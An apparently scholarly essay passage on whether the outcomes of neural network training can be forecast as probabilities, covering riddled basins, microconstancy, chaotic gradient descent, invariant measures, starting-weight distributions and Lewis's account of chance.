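Ly and Gong's smallest network has two hidden neurons with two weights each. It has one invariant subspace where the neurons are equal and another where they are opposite. The researchers chose starting points equally far from both, and for each ε they trained 10,000 pairs for 1,000 epochs. They found no riddling at a learning rate of 0.1, a mixture of riddled and ordinary regions at 1, and full riddling at 2.7. At 3, the chaos was temporary. In one run of 100,000 epochs, which they used to draw the chaotic attractor, the weights moved chaotically for about 94,000 epochs and then suddenly diverged.

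For a more realistic test, they used a version of VGG-12, a 12-layer image classifier, with only 12,036 weights. They trained it to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset after giving half of the training images wrong labels. The wrong labels made the task harder and made neurons vanish sooner. A neuron vanishes when all its weights shrink towards zero. They defined a run's destination as the set of neurons that had vanished after 30 epochs. A 255 × 255 grid of starting points, all on one plane through weight space, led to 1,772 different destinations.

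The researchers then measured the uncertainty fraction around a single reference starting point in an intricate part of the map. It stayed almost constant as ε shrank, giving an exponent of φ = 0.000 ± 0.002. They had fixed the batch order, and they repeated the measurement on CPUs with fully deterministic computation to rule out GPU rounding noise. The exponent was the same.

They also tried the smallest possible perturbations to the reference network, changing the last bit of one weight at a time. Of these changes, 60.7% led to the same destination, a share that a forecaster could use as a probability. Two networks drawn at random from the set had different destinations 47.7% of the time. If the other 39.3% all shared a second destination, the rate would be 2 × 0.607 × 0.393, which is also 47.7%. So there seem to have been essentially two destinations around this starting point, although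 the whole grid had 1,772.

### Destinations and behaviour

Networks that reach different destinations can still behave alike. The definition counts two networks as different if one has lost its third neuron and the other its fifth, even if renumbering the neurons would make them the same. Excluding runs in which the whole network collapsed to zero, the networks on the grid averaged 97.6% test accuracy, with a spread of only 0.5 points.

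Ly and Gong address this by also comparing the networks' answers. They trained 250 pairs for each ε and counted the inputs on which each pair disagreed. The disagreement rate levelled off at about 2.9% as the starting points moved closer together. This rate is more useful for forecasting behaviour than the count of destinations. The plateau fits Jordan's finding that changing one weight slightly has almost the same effect as changing the seed. Most answers were still the same in both networks, so a nearby run can be used to predict the typical answer, but not the doubtful ones.

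The same insensitivity to ε appeared in other image classifiers and in BERT, with various optimizers and settings. These networks are all small by current standards. Ly and Gong say that measuring riddling in full-scale networks would take too much compute, because it involves training tens of thousands of them. At lower learning rates both destinations and answers became reproducible, but the networks performed worse. In most of the set-ups tested, the learning rate that gave the best performance also gave poor reproducibility.

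### Is it really riddling?

Riddled basins would produce a flat uncertainty curve, but so could ordinary chaos at the start of training. At the rate measured in the digit-reading network at a learning rate of 10, a gap of 10⁻⁸ grows to full size within about 30 steps. The VGG-12 runs lasted about 14,000 steps, so at that rate even the smallest difference a computer can store would have had time to grow to full size. The border between destinations could then be an ordinary fractal with details too fine for 32-bit numbers to resolve.

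The exponent cannot be exactly zero at every scale. Measure theory guarantees that f(ε) falls to zero as ε does, provided that each basin has a definite size and together the basins fill the space. This applies to riddled basins too, although Ly and Gong treat it as typical of ordinary fractal borders. The fall can be extremely slow, as in the simplified system, where the exponent is 0.05. A measured value of 0.000 ± 0.002 means that the researchers saw no fall over the range they tested.

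Sensitivity late in training is another argument for riddling. Ly and Gong point out that an ordinary basin fills all the space near its attractor, so a small push there should have no effect, whereas a riddled basin has holes right up to the attractor. They think this explains the late sensitivity that Summers and Dinneen found. But those late disturbances may not have moved any network to another valley. *The Butterfly Effect* also found no loss barriers after small late pushes, which suggests that any holes remaining by then are rare or lead to very similar networks.

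Removing the symmetries may be the best way to separate the two explanations. Unlike general instability, riddling of this kind needs invariant subspaces. Ly and Gong's account therefore implies that two equally unstable networks may differ in reproducibility if only one has the symmetries. They cite evidence that removing symmetries makes outcomes depend less on the starting weights, though nobody has yet mapped the basins of the altered networks. They call riddling a "candidate organizing principle", which seems about right for the deep networks. The case is much stronger for the four-weight model, where they could analyse the mechanism mathematically.

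### Undecidable outcomes

The first version of Ly and Gong's paper also connected riddling with undecidability, which means that no algorithm can answer a question correctly in every case. The revised version limits this connection to idealized dynamical systems. This matters because a basin of attraction concerns where a system ends up after infinitely many steps, starting from a point with infinitely many digits.

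Parker (2003), in *Undecidability in Rn*, calls a set of starting points decidable if an algorithm that can read as many digits of the point as it needs always stops with the right answer, except on a set of measure zero. Sets with enough holes in them are undecidable in this sense. The algorithm has to stop after reading finitely many digits, and in a riddled basin the unread digits could always change the answer.

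Parker adds that these sets are often still "recursively approximable", which means that an algorithm can give the right answer for all but an arbitrarily small share of starting points. In the simplified system, the algorithm follows a run until it escapes or until y falls below one millionth. In the second case it outputs "sinks". That answer is never certain, but at most one in a million of the runs that reach that distance will escape later.

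Actual training stops after a finite number of steps, which removes the undecidability. If the simplified system stops after 1,000 steps, its result depends only on the starting y and the first 1,000 binary digits of x. A network's starting weights also have finitely many digits, so running the training on a deterministic machine settles the outcome, as it did in Ly and Gong's control experiment.

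Finite precision also limits what we can prove from pictures of riddled basins, because no computer can draw holes finer than the spacing of its numbers. In *Computing the Uncomputable, or, The Discrete Charm of Second-Order Simulacra*, Parker (2006) discusses simulations that suggest a system behaves non-computably. Parker finds the usual defence of these simulations problematic but sees general reasons to think they are accurate.

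Riddling would still prevent forecasters from training from one starting point and assuming that its close neighbours end in the same place, as they could if the border between basins were smooth. In the patch around Ly and Gong's reference network, that assumption fails nearly half the time, even for neighbours that differ only in the last bits of their weights. Knowing the starting weights to more digits would not help unless the forecaster had every digit and carried out the whole run.

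## How a spread of starting points becomes outcome probabilities

The 30% in the two-valley example depends on the starting range, and would be 50% if the starting weights covered −0.5 to 0.5. The odds of red in roulette don't seem to depend on a similar assumption, since everyone agrees on them without knowing exactly how often croupiers use each speed. The usual explanation is the method of arbitrary functions, which Henri Poincaré put forward in 1896 and Eberhard Hopf developed in the 1930s, according to the catalogue description of Engel's *A Road to Randomness in Physical Systems* (1992).

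### Why croupiers agree on the odds

In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, Strevens uses a wheel with equal red and black sections and assumes that its starting speed alone determines where it stops. Suppose the wheel has 20 alternating sections and friction slows it by 0.1 turns per second every second. A wheel that starts at v turns per second then makes 5v² turns. It makes 20 turns at v = 2 and 20.05 turns at v = 2.0025, which takes it one section further and changes the colour. If we colour each speed by its result, the stripes near v = 2 are about 0.0025 wide, and any modest range of speeds is about half red.

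Strevens calls this pattern microconstancy. It means that every small but not too small range of starting conditions contains the outcomes in the same proportions. The proportion that leads to red, here one half, is the strike ratio for red. If a third of the sections were red, it would be a third. The strike ratio depends on the wheel and the laws of motion, not on who spins.

The distribution of speeds still matters a little. It has to be smooth, meaning roughly flat over neighbouring stripes, so that each red stripe gets about as much probability as the black one beside it. In the blog post *Microequiprobability*, Schwarz objects that "roughly flat" is too loose. Schwarz took a plausible curve with one hump and repeated a small section of it many times. Neighbouring stripes remained about as similar in probability as before, but the chance of red rose above 55%. This happened because the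 colour that gains slightly on the way up a single hump loses on the way down, whereas repeating a section of one slope adds up the gains with no losses to offset them.

A comment under the post gives a more exact condition. For stripes of equal width w and a probability density f,

|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ w ∫ |f′(x)| dx

The integral adds up all the rises and falls of the curve, so for a single hump it is twice the peak height. Suppose the spins average 20 turns and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 turns. Each stripe is 0.05 turns wide and the peak height is about 0.2, so the two probabilities differ by at most 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. The chance of red is therefore between 49% and 51%. The same bounds hold for any other single-humped curve with that peak height.

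A machine accurate to 0.0001 turns per second could get red on almost every spin. The wheel would still be microconstant, but the speeds would no longer be smooth at the scale of the stripes. Strevens notes that a wobbling wheel, on the other hand, might not be microconstant. If the wobble made 60% of slow speeds and 40% of fast speeds end on red, a weak croupier and a strong one would get different odds, even if their speeds were smoothly distributed. The two-valley network with a low learning rate is an extreme case of a system that isn't microconstant. Every region away from zero contains only one outcome, so the odds depend entirely on where the starting weights lie.

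Hopf pointed out that the stripes get narrower as the wheel spins faster. In the limit, any distribution with a density gives the same odds, which is why the functions can be "arbitrary". Strevens replies that a wheel's behaviour at speeds nobody can reach is irrelevant to its actual results. Training runs have a similar limitation because they stop after a fixed number of steps.

The argument also covers repeated spins. As a croupier tires, the speed of each spin is related to the one before, but the colours will still be independent if the joint distribution of successive speeds is smooth enough. This independence matters when estimating a probability by counting outcomes.

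### A chaotic map with exact odds

The map x → 4x(1 − x), a form of the logistic map, turns any number between 0 and 1 into another. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. A small error in x roughly doubles at each step. After 23 steps, an error of 10⁻⁷ has grown by a factor of about 8 million, to 0.84, so a forecast of the exact value is useless, but almost every run still spends a third of its time above 0.75.

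To see why, write x = sin²(πu/2), with u between 0 and 1. The double-angle formula for sine shows that the map doubles the angle, so u changes by a simple rule:

u → 2u if u ≤ 1/2, and u → 2 − 2u if u > 1/2

Each step stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it back on itself. The points that land in any small interval come from two intervals, each half as long, so an even distribution of u stays even. Mathematicians call a distribution that a map leaves unchanged an invariant measure.

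Solving for u gives u = (2/π) arcsin √x. Since the distribution of u is even, the probability of a value no greater than x is

F(x) = (2/π) arcsin √x

At x = 0.75, √x is √3/2, whose arcsine is π/3. So F(0.75) = 2/3, which leaves 1/3 above 0.75.

That is the share for a large collection of runs. In a single run, each step deletes the first binary digit of u and, if it was a 1, swaps the 0s and 1s in the remaining digits. Émile Borel proved in 1909 that in almost every number, each block of binary digits occurs as often as it would in coin tosses. Almost every run therefore visits each interval of u in proportion to its length. There are infinitely many exceptions, such as x = 0.75, which the map never moves, but their total length is zero.

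A forecaster usually wants the odds at one particular time, and here the map works like the wheel. A plot of u after 23 steps against its starting value has about 4.2 million identical spikes, each about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ wide. In every spike, exactly a third of the starting values lead to an x above 0.75. If a forecaster knows the starting u to within a range of 10⁻⁵, that range contains about 42 spikes, so the right probability is within one percentage point of 1/3. After only five steps the spikes are 1/16 wide, and the same knowledge is usually enough to tell whether x will be above 0.75.

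Chaos can make the odds less dependent on the choice of starting distribution. With a learning rate of 2, the two-valley map triples an angle that determines the weight at each step. After 1,000 steps, the weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, whether the starting weights cover −0.7 to 0.3 or −0.5 to 0.5. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to justify the starting range, although they can no longer predict a single run.

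### Franklin on weather probabilities

Franklin (2025), in *(Some) Weather Probabilities are Ontic and Objective*, argues that the same kind of convergence makes some weather probabilities features of the world. Chaotic systems often have an attractor, a set of states that all nearby trajectories approach. Many also mix, so any bundle of trajectories spreads over the attractor like ink in water. As a result, a huge range of starting distributions lead to the same final one, and people with different information about the start should agree on the odds.

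Franklin cares about this partly for legal reasons. Some court cases hold large emitters of greenhouse gases responsible for extreme weather by comparing an event's probability with and without the emissions. If these probabilities only described scientists' beliefs, a change in them would not be a change in the weather.

An exact state of a deterministic system can lead to only one outcome, so Franklin still needs a spread of starting states. Outside disturbances or quantum mechanics can supply it, as long as the spread is smooth. Wayne Myrvold's account is similar, but he lets the starting distribution represent ignorance and so calls the resulting probabilities "epistemic chances". When a model is trained on ordinary settings, the unpredictable timing of GPU cores is the kind of disturbance Franklin describes. Deterministic mode removes it, so the only spread comes from the choice of seed.

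Franklin limits the argument to medium-term forecasts. Over a few minutes, chaos has too little time to have much effect, and anyone who sees rain and dark clouds can expect more rain. But the medium term poses a difficulty too. If the atmosphere had mixed completely by next Tuesday, the right forecast would be the usual frequency of rain for the season, whatever today's weather. Medium-term forecasts are useful because they can do better than that, so today's weather must still affect the chance of rain.

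The argument may still work if small differences mix quickly while large weather patterns persist. Many slightly different descriptions of today's atmosphere would then give the same chance of rain, though a description of another day's atmosphere might give a different chance. A forecast from a saved training checkpoint could be objective in the same limited way.

### Gradient descent that behaves like random sampling

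Training could produce robust odds if it also mixed its starting points. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (Kong and Tao, 2020) shows how this can happen without random batches. The paper's loss is the sum of a broad shape f₀ and a fine ripple of length scale ε. One example is a slightly tilted two-valley loss with two overlapping ripples and ε = 0.01. Making the ripples finer reduces their height but not their slope, so they are shallow but steep.

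With a learning rate far below ε, a run settles in one of the ripple's many small dips. With a learning rate comparable to ε or larger, but still much less than 1, the steps are too long to follow the ripple. Its slope then acts like a random push:

x(t+1) ≈ x(t) − ηf₀′(x(t)) + ηζ

Here ζ stands for a random draw from the distribution of ripple slopes, with its sign reversed.

Kong and Tao impose two conditions on the ripple, one on its slopes and one on its curvature. As the ripple gets finer, its slopes near every point must approach the same bounded distribution, with an average of zero. This resembles microconstancy, since every small region must contain the slopes in the same proportions. The size of the curvature times ε must stay bounded, and the average logarithm of this product over any region must approach the same number m. If the map is also ergodic, meaning that time averages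 along a run match averages over an invariant measure, the Lyapunov exponent is approximately m + ln(η/ε).

In one experiment, the broad shape was x⁴/4 and the ripple was ε sin(x/ε), with ε = 10⁻⁶ and a learning rate of 0.1. Here m = −ln 2, so the exponent is about 10.8, and a sufficiently small gap grows about 50,000 times per step. Yet a collection of runs from arbitrary starting points approached a stable distribution, and so did the positions that a single run visited over time. Both were close to a rescaled Gibbs distribution, a form borrowed from statistical physics, with a density proportional to

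exp(−2f₀(x)/(ησ²))

where σ² is the variance of the ripple's slopes. In this example σ² = 1/2, so the density is proportional to exp(−10x⁴). It gives a probability of about 88% that the weight will be between −0.5 and 0.5 at a late step, even though nobody could predict its exact value.

The proofs cover less than the simulations. Kong and Tao prove that the version with real random pushes converges to a unique distribution if f₀ is strongly convex, roughly a single bowl. They also prove that the invariant measures of the deterministic map approach those of the random one as the ripple gets finer, but this proof assumes that the deterministic map has invariant measures with a density. That assumption can fail. For any smooth periodic ripple, they can construct a convex f₀ and a large learning rate for which every invariant measure is concentrated on fixed points. They have only numerical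 evidence for mixing, which a forecast from a spread of starting points needs.

A loss with several valleys can also have several long-run distributions. In the two-valley loss, the wall between a valley and the central ridge has a maximum slope of about 0.385. If the ripple's slope never exceeds 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.1, a run that starts at 0.5 cannot leave the right-hand valley. The ripple makes the run's position within that valley unpredictable, but the odds for that position are robust. For starting points like this one, the ripple does not affect which valley the run ends in.

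Kong and Tao also trained a small network with 16 hidden neurons to predict the noise made by an airfoil, a wing-shaped body. With a learning rate of 0.02, the network's weights kept changing and approached a statistical distribution, while with 0.0005 they settled in a local minimum.

### When the loss settles but the weights do not

The weights of larger networks can also keep changing after the loss has levelled off. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a 101-layer image classifier on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and also trained the language model Transformer-XL. In both, the gradient stayed well above zero while the loss stabilised, even when the classifier was trained for 300 epochs at a constant learning rate. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so these networks had not reached one.

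Zhang and colleagues propose that the distribution of the weights settles instead. If F is the training update, an invariant measure μ satisfies

μ(A) = μ(F⁻¹(A))

for every measurable set of weights A. For a deterministic update, F⁻¹(A) is the set of weights that the next step takes into A. With random batches, the right-hand side becomes the average probability of landing in A. Weights drawn from μ keep moving, but their average loss stays the same.

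Zhang and colleagues' main theorem is that the average expected change in loss per step approaches zero as a run gets longer. This is weaker than it may sound, because the changes in loss along a run add up to the difference between its first and last values. Their average therefore has to shrink if the loss stays bounded, whether or not the run is chaotic. The main step in the proof is showing that the weights stay bounded. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the time averages may not converge and that there may be no single distribution for all starting points. The theorem also describes an average over the run, while developers deploy the last network. On CIFAR-10, where the network overfits its training data, the gradient did go to zero.

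Ordinary training recipes also lower the learning rate during the run, which changes the map and therefore its invariant measures. Zhang and colleagues prove that a large enough cut lowers the expected loss at the next step. They do not establish how the weights move from one invariant measure to another, which a forecaster would need to know to predict the finished network.

A network's behaviour may be easier to forecast than its weights. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) notes that a training map generally has infinitely many invariant measures, so two starting points can lead to different long-run averages of the weights. Some properties of the function the network computes can still converge to the same distribution. For example, two networks that differ only in how their neurons are numbered have different weights but compute the same function.

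### What has followed since 2025

Recent proofs show that starting points with different outcomes can be mixed together at small scales, but not in what proportions. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* studies a model that learns two weights whose product equals a target. With a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the solutions that training can stably reach have curvatures between 2 and 4. Liang and Montúfar prove that every neighbourhood of the border between convergence and divergence, however small, contains sets of starting points with positive measure that lead to any chosen part of that range. They then trained a three-layer network on two classes of CIFAR-10 and found that at high learning rates its final curvature also took almost all values below 2 divided by the learning rate. They leave for future work whether starting points lead to these solutions in even or otherwise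 predictable proportions.

A guarantee that holds for every possible outcome would make the proportions less important. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, fix the sequence of random batches and study the whole attractor that training approaches, which can be a fractal. They use a measure of the attractor's dimension to bound the worst gap between training loss and true loss anywhere on it. They tested the theory on simple networks and on the language model GPT-2. Such a bound needs no starting distribution, but a forecaster can't use it to work out whether some behaviour has a 3% or a 30% chance.

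*Stochastic learning flow* (2026) tracks a distribution of weights through training with equations for its mean and covariance. The edge of stability, where curvature hovers near 2/η, is a stationary state of these equations, and noise from small batches shifts it to lower curvature. The mean and covariance are not enough to forecast which valley a run will reach. In the two-valley example, a 30:70 split between +1 and −1 has a mean of −0.4 and a variance of 0.84, but a bell curve with a single peak can have the same mean and variance.

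A high learning rate also doesn't guarantee chaos. *Rod Flow* (2026) describes wild fluctuations as training reaches the edge of stability, followed by a steady phase in which the size of the gradient changes smoothly. It aims to track that phase with an ordinary differential equation. Dynamics this regular may do little further mixing, in which case any robust odds would have to come from earlier in training.

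### Are the proportions the same everywhere?

A flat uncertainty curve, like the one Ly and Gong measured, shows that outcomes stay mixed at the smallest scales tested. Microconstancy also requires them to be mixed in the same proportions in every region. Suppose 20% of the starting points in the left half of a region and 80% of those in the right half lead to some outcome, with fine mixing in both halves. Two neighbouring points then differ in whether they lead to that outcome in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases, however close they are, so the curve is flat. But the outcome's probability is 20% if all the starting points lie in the left half, and 50% if they cover both halves evenly.

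Comparing near and distant pairs can reveal the difference. Two starting points drawn at random from the whole region disagree in 50% of cases, compared with 32% for neighbours. If p is the local share of an outcome that either happens or doesn't, then

variance of p across regions = (distant disagreement − near disagreement) / 2

In the example this is 0.09, so p has a standard deviation of 0.3, which is correct when p is 0.2 in one half and 0.8 in the other. The formula assumes that neighbours are independent draws from the local mixture. If they are more alike than independent draws would be, it overestimates the variation in p.

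After long training, pairs of Jordan's image classifiers disagreed on 5.19% of images when their seeds differed and 5.14% when the only difference was a change to one weight. If all the disagreement came from a fifth of the images, each with two plausible answers, this gap would mean that the local odds vary by three or four percentage points between seeds. That is encouraging for microconstancy, provided the rates come from enough starting points to make such a small gap reliable. After short training the gap was larger, at 1.0 to 1.5 points, which suggests that mixing takes time, as it does in the logistic map.

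The destinations of Ly and Gong's runs suggest the opposite. The tiny patch they examined seems to have had only two destinations, but the whole grid had 1,772, so at least 2.7% of its runs must have ended somewhere other than the two most common. A recipe can therefore give robust odds for a network's answers without giving them for its internal structure.

A direct test would start with 50 seeds and one outcome, such as whether the network answers a particular question correctly. For each seed, the experimenter would train 200 copies, each with a small random perturbation to the starting weights, and record the share that produce the outcome. If the true share is 30% for every seed, chance alone would give the 50 measured shares a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points. A much larger spread would mean that the odds differ from seed to seed. Repeating the test with larger and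 smaller perturbations would show the scale at which the odds become equal, if they ever do. Each perturbation size takes 10,000 runs, which is feasible for small classifiers but not for large language models.

The experimenter should also change the starting distribution, because a small change has a large effect when there are many weights. If a million weights come from the same bell curve centred on zero, their length (the square root of the sum of their squares) varies by only about 0.07% between seeds. Making every weight 1% larger therefore moves practically all the starting points outside the region that the original distribution covers. Equal odds around 50 ordinary seeds would not guarantee the same odds after this change, so the experimenter would have to repeat the test around the rescaled starting points.

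## Which distribution over starting points a forecast should use

Unless training mixes its starting points thoroughly, the forecast probabilities depend on the starting distribution, so a forecaster needs a reason to prefer one. Physicists and philosophers have proposed several general ways to choose one, but most work badly for training. It is usually easier to use the distribution that programmers have written into the training code.

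### Equal probabilities for what?

According to the principle of indifference, someone with no reason to favour any possibility should give them all the same probability. But it can be hard to decide what counts as one possibility. *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry* (Robertson and Franklin, 2024), a review of a book by Wayne Myrvold, repeats his example of a book whose colour you don't know. The probability that it is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a third if they are "red", "blue" and "green".

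For a continuous quantity, forecasters who have the same information and follow the same principle can get different answers, depending on how they describe the quantity. Suppose they know only that the two-valley network's starting weight θ lies between −0.7 and 0.3. One forecaster gives equal probability to equal lengths of θ and gets a 30% chance of ending at +1. A second does the same with the cube of θ, which lies between −0.343 and 0.027. The cube is positive exactly when θ is, but the chance is now 0.027/0.37, or about 7%. A third gives equal probability to each 32-bit number in the range, because a computer can store only finitely many numbers. These numbers are denser near zero, so almost as many lie between 0 and 0.3 as between −0.7 and 0, and the chance is 49.8%.

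The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky used coin tosses to argue that the uniform distribution is the correct one. An endless series of tosses, written as 0s and 1s, can be read as the binary digits of a number u between 0 and 1. If every series of a given length is equally likely, u is uniformly distributed. Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, objects that there are infinitely many ways to match series with numbers. Matching each series with sin²(πu/2) instead of u gives the invariant measure of the logistic map, and the probability of a number above 0.75 rises from a quarter to a third. Werndl concludes that the choice of measure has to take into account the dynamics as well as the set of possible states.

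### Distributions that the dynamics leave unchanged

Physicists usually require a stationary distribution (also called an invariant measure) over starting points. Myrvold (2014), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, explains why this makes sense for a gas in equilibrium. The molecules keep moving, but a large collection of such gases should show no overall tendency to change. Classical mechanics also preserves volume in the space of positions and momenta, so a distribution that is uniform over that space stays uniform.

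Gradient descent at a low learning rate doesn't preserve volume, because it draws weights near a minimum closer together. In the two-valley network with η = 0.1, the only stationary distributions for weights between −3 and 3 put all their probability on −1, 0 and +1, where the gradient is zero. Any split among the three is stationary, so the requirement allows a 30% probability of +1, but also 5% or 95%. Werndl makes the same point with a map that leaves every number unchanged, for which every distribution is stationary.

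A stationary distribution is easier to justify for chaotic maps, but it is still the wrong one to use at the start. Robertson and Franklin describe Myrvold's "parabola gadget", in which a ball moves back and forth between a diagonal line and a parabola, following the logistic map. After only five moves, quite different starting distributions have all come close to the stationary one. Forecasters can then substitute the stationary distribution for the true one, but they had no reason to use it before the ball moved. A forecaster who has just measured the ball's position should use that measurement to predict where the ball will be after one move.

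Myrvold adds that the stationary distribution can be plainly false as a description of a system's past. It gives a high probability to a cup of water having been in equilibrium for a long time, even if we watched an ice cube melt in it a few minutes ago. A stationary distribution for training is similarly wrong about the start of a run, because it describes networks that have been training for a long time, which are nothing like freshly drawn random weights.

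### Werndl's proposal

Werndl keeps stationarity but adds a connection to how people might actually start the system. Different experimenters prepare a system differently, so Werndl considers a class of starting distributions. Werndl assumes that, under each distribution, shifting a region slightly changes its probability only slightly. This is equivalent to giving zero probability to every set of zero volume. Werndl also assumes that every open region has positive probability under at least one distribution in the class.

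A good measure should then give a set zero size exactly when every starting distribution in the class gives it zero probability. Werndl proves that the standard measures of statistical mechanics and of maps like the logistic map meet this condition, and that any other measure that meets it gives zero size to the same sets. If the system is also ergodic, only one measure qualifies. A second version of the argument replaces "zero" with "very small".

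The strength of this proposal is that nobody needs to know the true starting distribution, because a conclusion about almost all starting points holds for every distribution in the class. But agreement about sets of zero or tiny size isn't enough to support a 30% forecast. The even distribution and the logistic map's measure agree about which sets have zero size, yet they give 25% and 33% for a starting value above 0.75. Ergodicity singles out the logistic map's measure as the measure of size, but Werndl says that such a measure need not be the probability distribution of any experiment.

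The conditions also fit training poorly. In the two-valley network with a low learning rate, no measure can satisfy all of them, because a stationary measure must be concentrated on three points, and every starting distribution in Werndl's class gives those points zero probability. The assumption about this class is also doubtful. Its usual defence is that experimenters cannot prepare a gas more precisely, but a programmer can set every bit of every weight.

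### A distribution written in the code

That accuracy makes the problem easier for training. A typical recipe draws each starting weight from a bell curve centred on zero, with a width set in the code. The forecasters who disagreed about θ and its cube could read the program. If it draws θ uniformly from −0.7 to 0.3, the answer is 30%, and the other two forecasters are wrong about the procedure.

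The limited number of seeds, about 4.3 billion if they are 32-bit numbers, hardly affects ordinary forecasts but can matter for very rare outcomes. If the ideal bell curves give an outcome a probability of 30% and the generator's output behaves like independent draws, the share of seeds that lead to the outcome will typically differ from 30% by about 0.0007 percentage points. If the ideal probability is instead one in ten billion, there is a 65% chance that no seed produces the outcome.

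Before anyone chooses the seed, the training procedure determines the distribution over starting points, provided that the seed is chosen at random or at least independently of the outcome. People often choose seeds by habit. For example, *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for seeds 42 and 43. This is usually harmless, because the generator scrambles the seed so thoroughly that a familiar number has no more connection with the result than any other. But if ten groups train the same recipe in deterministic mode with seed 42, their ten runs should count as only one experiment.

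Choosing a seed for its results changes the probability that the released network has a given skill. Suppose 30% of runs produce the skill, and a developer trains ten networks from different random seeds and releases one that has the skill if any do. The probability that the released network has it is then 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

Discarding runs has a similar effect. Suppose 30% of runs produce a bad behaviour, and the developer's tests reject half of those runs and a tenth of the others. Then 15% of all runs have the behaviour and pass, and 63% lack it and pass, so the right forecast for a passing run is 15/78, or 19%. Selection can also make the behaviour more likely in a released network than in a randomly chosen run. This happens if the developer keeps only the most accurate networks and the behaviour is more common among them. A forecaster who sees only released models, or only the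 code, may not know that the developer discarded any runs.

Engineers who change a recipe midway cause a different problem. If they decided in advance to return to the last checkpoint and halve the learning rate whenever the loss jumps, that rule is part of the recipe, and runs from other seeds can follow it. If they improvise, there may be no fact about what they would have done with another seed, and so no definite share of seeds that lead to the outcome. Earlier runs of the original recipe then support a forecast only up to the change. After that, the best evidence comes from training several copies with the new settings from the checkpoint where those settings take effect.

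### When networks forget their initialization

If training erases the effects of the starting distribution, a mistake about that distribution does little harm to the forecast. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether training does this by varying the scale of the random starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5 in 25 steps. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with five optimizers and five batch sizes, using ten seeds for each combination. They averaged test accuracy over the seeds at each scale, and defined the network's memory of its initialization as the gap between the highest and lowest averages.

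With plain gradient descent on random batches of 128 and a low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. All the networks learned the training images almost perfectly, so a developer watching only training accuracy would have missed the difference. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs barely changed the gap. With the same learning rate and batch size, the optimizers Adam, AdamW and Muon reduced the gap to between 4.0 and 4.7 percentage points. A well-tuned standard recipe, with a higher learning rate, momentum, altered copies of the images and a penalty on large weights, reduced it to 0.0 points and reached 94.2% accuracy.

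More training alone may not erase the effect of a run's starting point. In the model that learns two weights, u and v, with a product of 1, gradient descent with extremely small steps never changes u² − v². A run that starts at u = 2, v = 0 ends at about u = 2.06, v = 0.49, while one that starts at u = v = 0.5 ends at u = v = 1. Both fit the target perfectly, but their weights stay different however long they run. A penalty of strength λ on large weights removes this difference by shrinking u² − v² by a factor of e^(−2s), where s is λ times the sum of all the learning rates so far.

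Real classifiers are more complicated, but the same quantity was a useful guide. With batches of 128 and a moderate learning rate, the gap was 17.4 points under a penalty that brought s to about 0.94 by the end of training, and less than 1 point under one that brought s to about 4.7. Large steps and small batches also help networks forget, though more slowly. Das and colleagues have proved these formulas only for simple linear networks, so they treat them as a way to organise their results.

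Das and colleagues changed the scale 25-fold without affecting the standard recipe's average accuracy, which is encouraging for forecasts of that average. But they varied only the scale, and only in one family of image classifiers. Two starting distributions with the same average accuracy could still differ in how often they lead to a rare behaviour.

A run can forget the scale without forgetting the seed. Li and colleagues found that untrained language models are strongly biased towards certain tokens. They gave the models 10,000 random sequences and recorded the most likely next token for each. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, a model with 1.2 billion weights gave the same token 6.35% of the time with seed 42, and a different one 10.2% of the time with seed 43. An even spread over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give each 0.002%. Li and colleagues report that these biases persist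 through training, and they use them to tell apart finished models that differ only in their initialization. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, also found that they could recognise which model wrote a text when the models had the same training data, in some cases even when only the random seed differed.

Traces of the seed that persist through training don't undermine a forecast made before anyone chooses the seed, because the starting distribution already includes every seed's peculiarities in the right proportions. They matter more to a forecaster who knows the seed, who could examine the untrained network using almost no compute and might learn something about the trained one. It's unclear how much, because a trace can identify a model without helping to predict its abilities, and rerunning a seed can produce a model barely closer to the original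 than one trained from a new seed.

### Lewis on chance and belief

Suppose a developer has set the seed to 42 and is running the machine in deterministic mode. The code and the seed determine the result, but nobody knows what it is. Whether there is still a 30% chance depends on what chances are.

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis approaches chance through its effect on belief. He calls the connection the Principal Principle:

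C(A | X and E) = x

C stands for any reasonable initial degrees of belief, and X is the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x. E is any admissible evidence, meaning evidence that affects belief in A only by affecting belief about the chance of A. If you are certain that a coin is fair, you should be 50% confident of heads on the next toss, even if it has landed heads in 86 of the last 100 tosses. A report from someone who saw the next toss land would be inadmissible evidence, and you should take it into account when deciding how confident to be.

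The principle also applies when someone is uncertain about the chance. Lewis imagines someone who gives 27% credence to a 50% chance of heads, 22% to a 35% chance, and 51% to an 80% chance. That person's confidence in heads should be 0.27 × 50% + 0.22 × 35% + 0.51 × 80% = 62%.

The chance of an outcome can change with time. In another of Lewis's examples, a person who chooses turns in a labyrinth by tossing a coin has a 42% chance at 11:00 of reaching the centre by noon. After some bad turns the chance is 26%, after some good ones it is 78%, and on arrival it is 100%. Similarly, if radioactive decay supplies the seed for a training run, the chance of an outcome can be 30% before the seed is drawn and either 0% or 100% afterwards. On ordinary hardware settings, the chance might stay between 0% and 100% for longer. Lewis thought that coin tosses could be genuinely chancy because air resistance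 depends partly on chance events among molecules, and the timing of GPU cores may depend on such events too.

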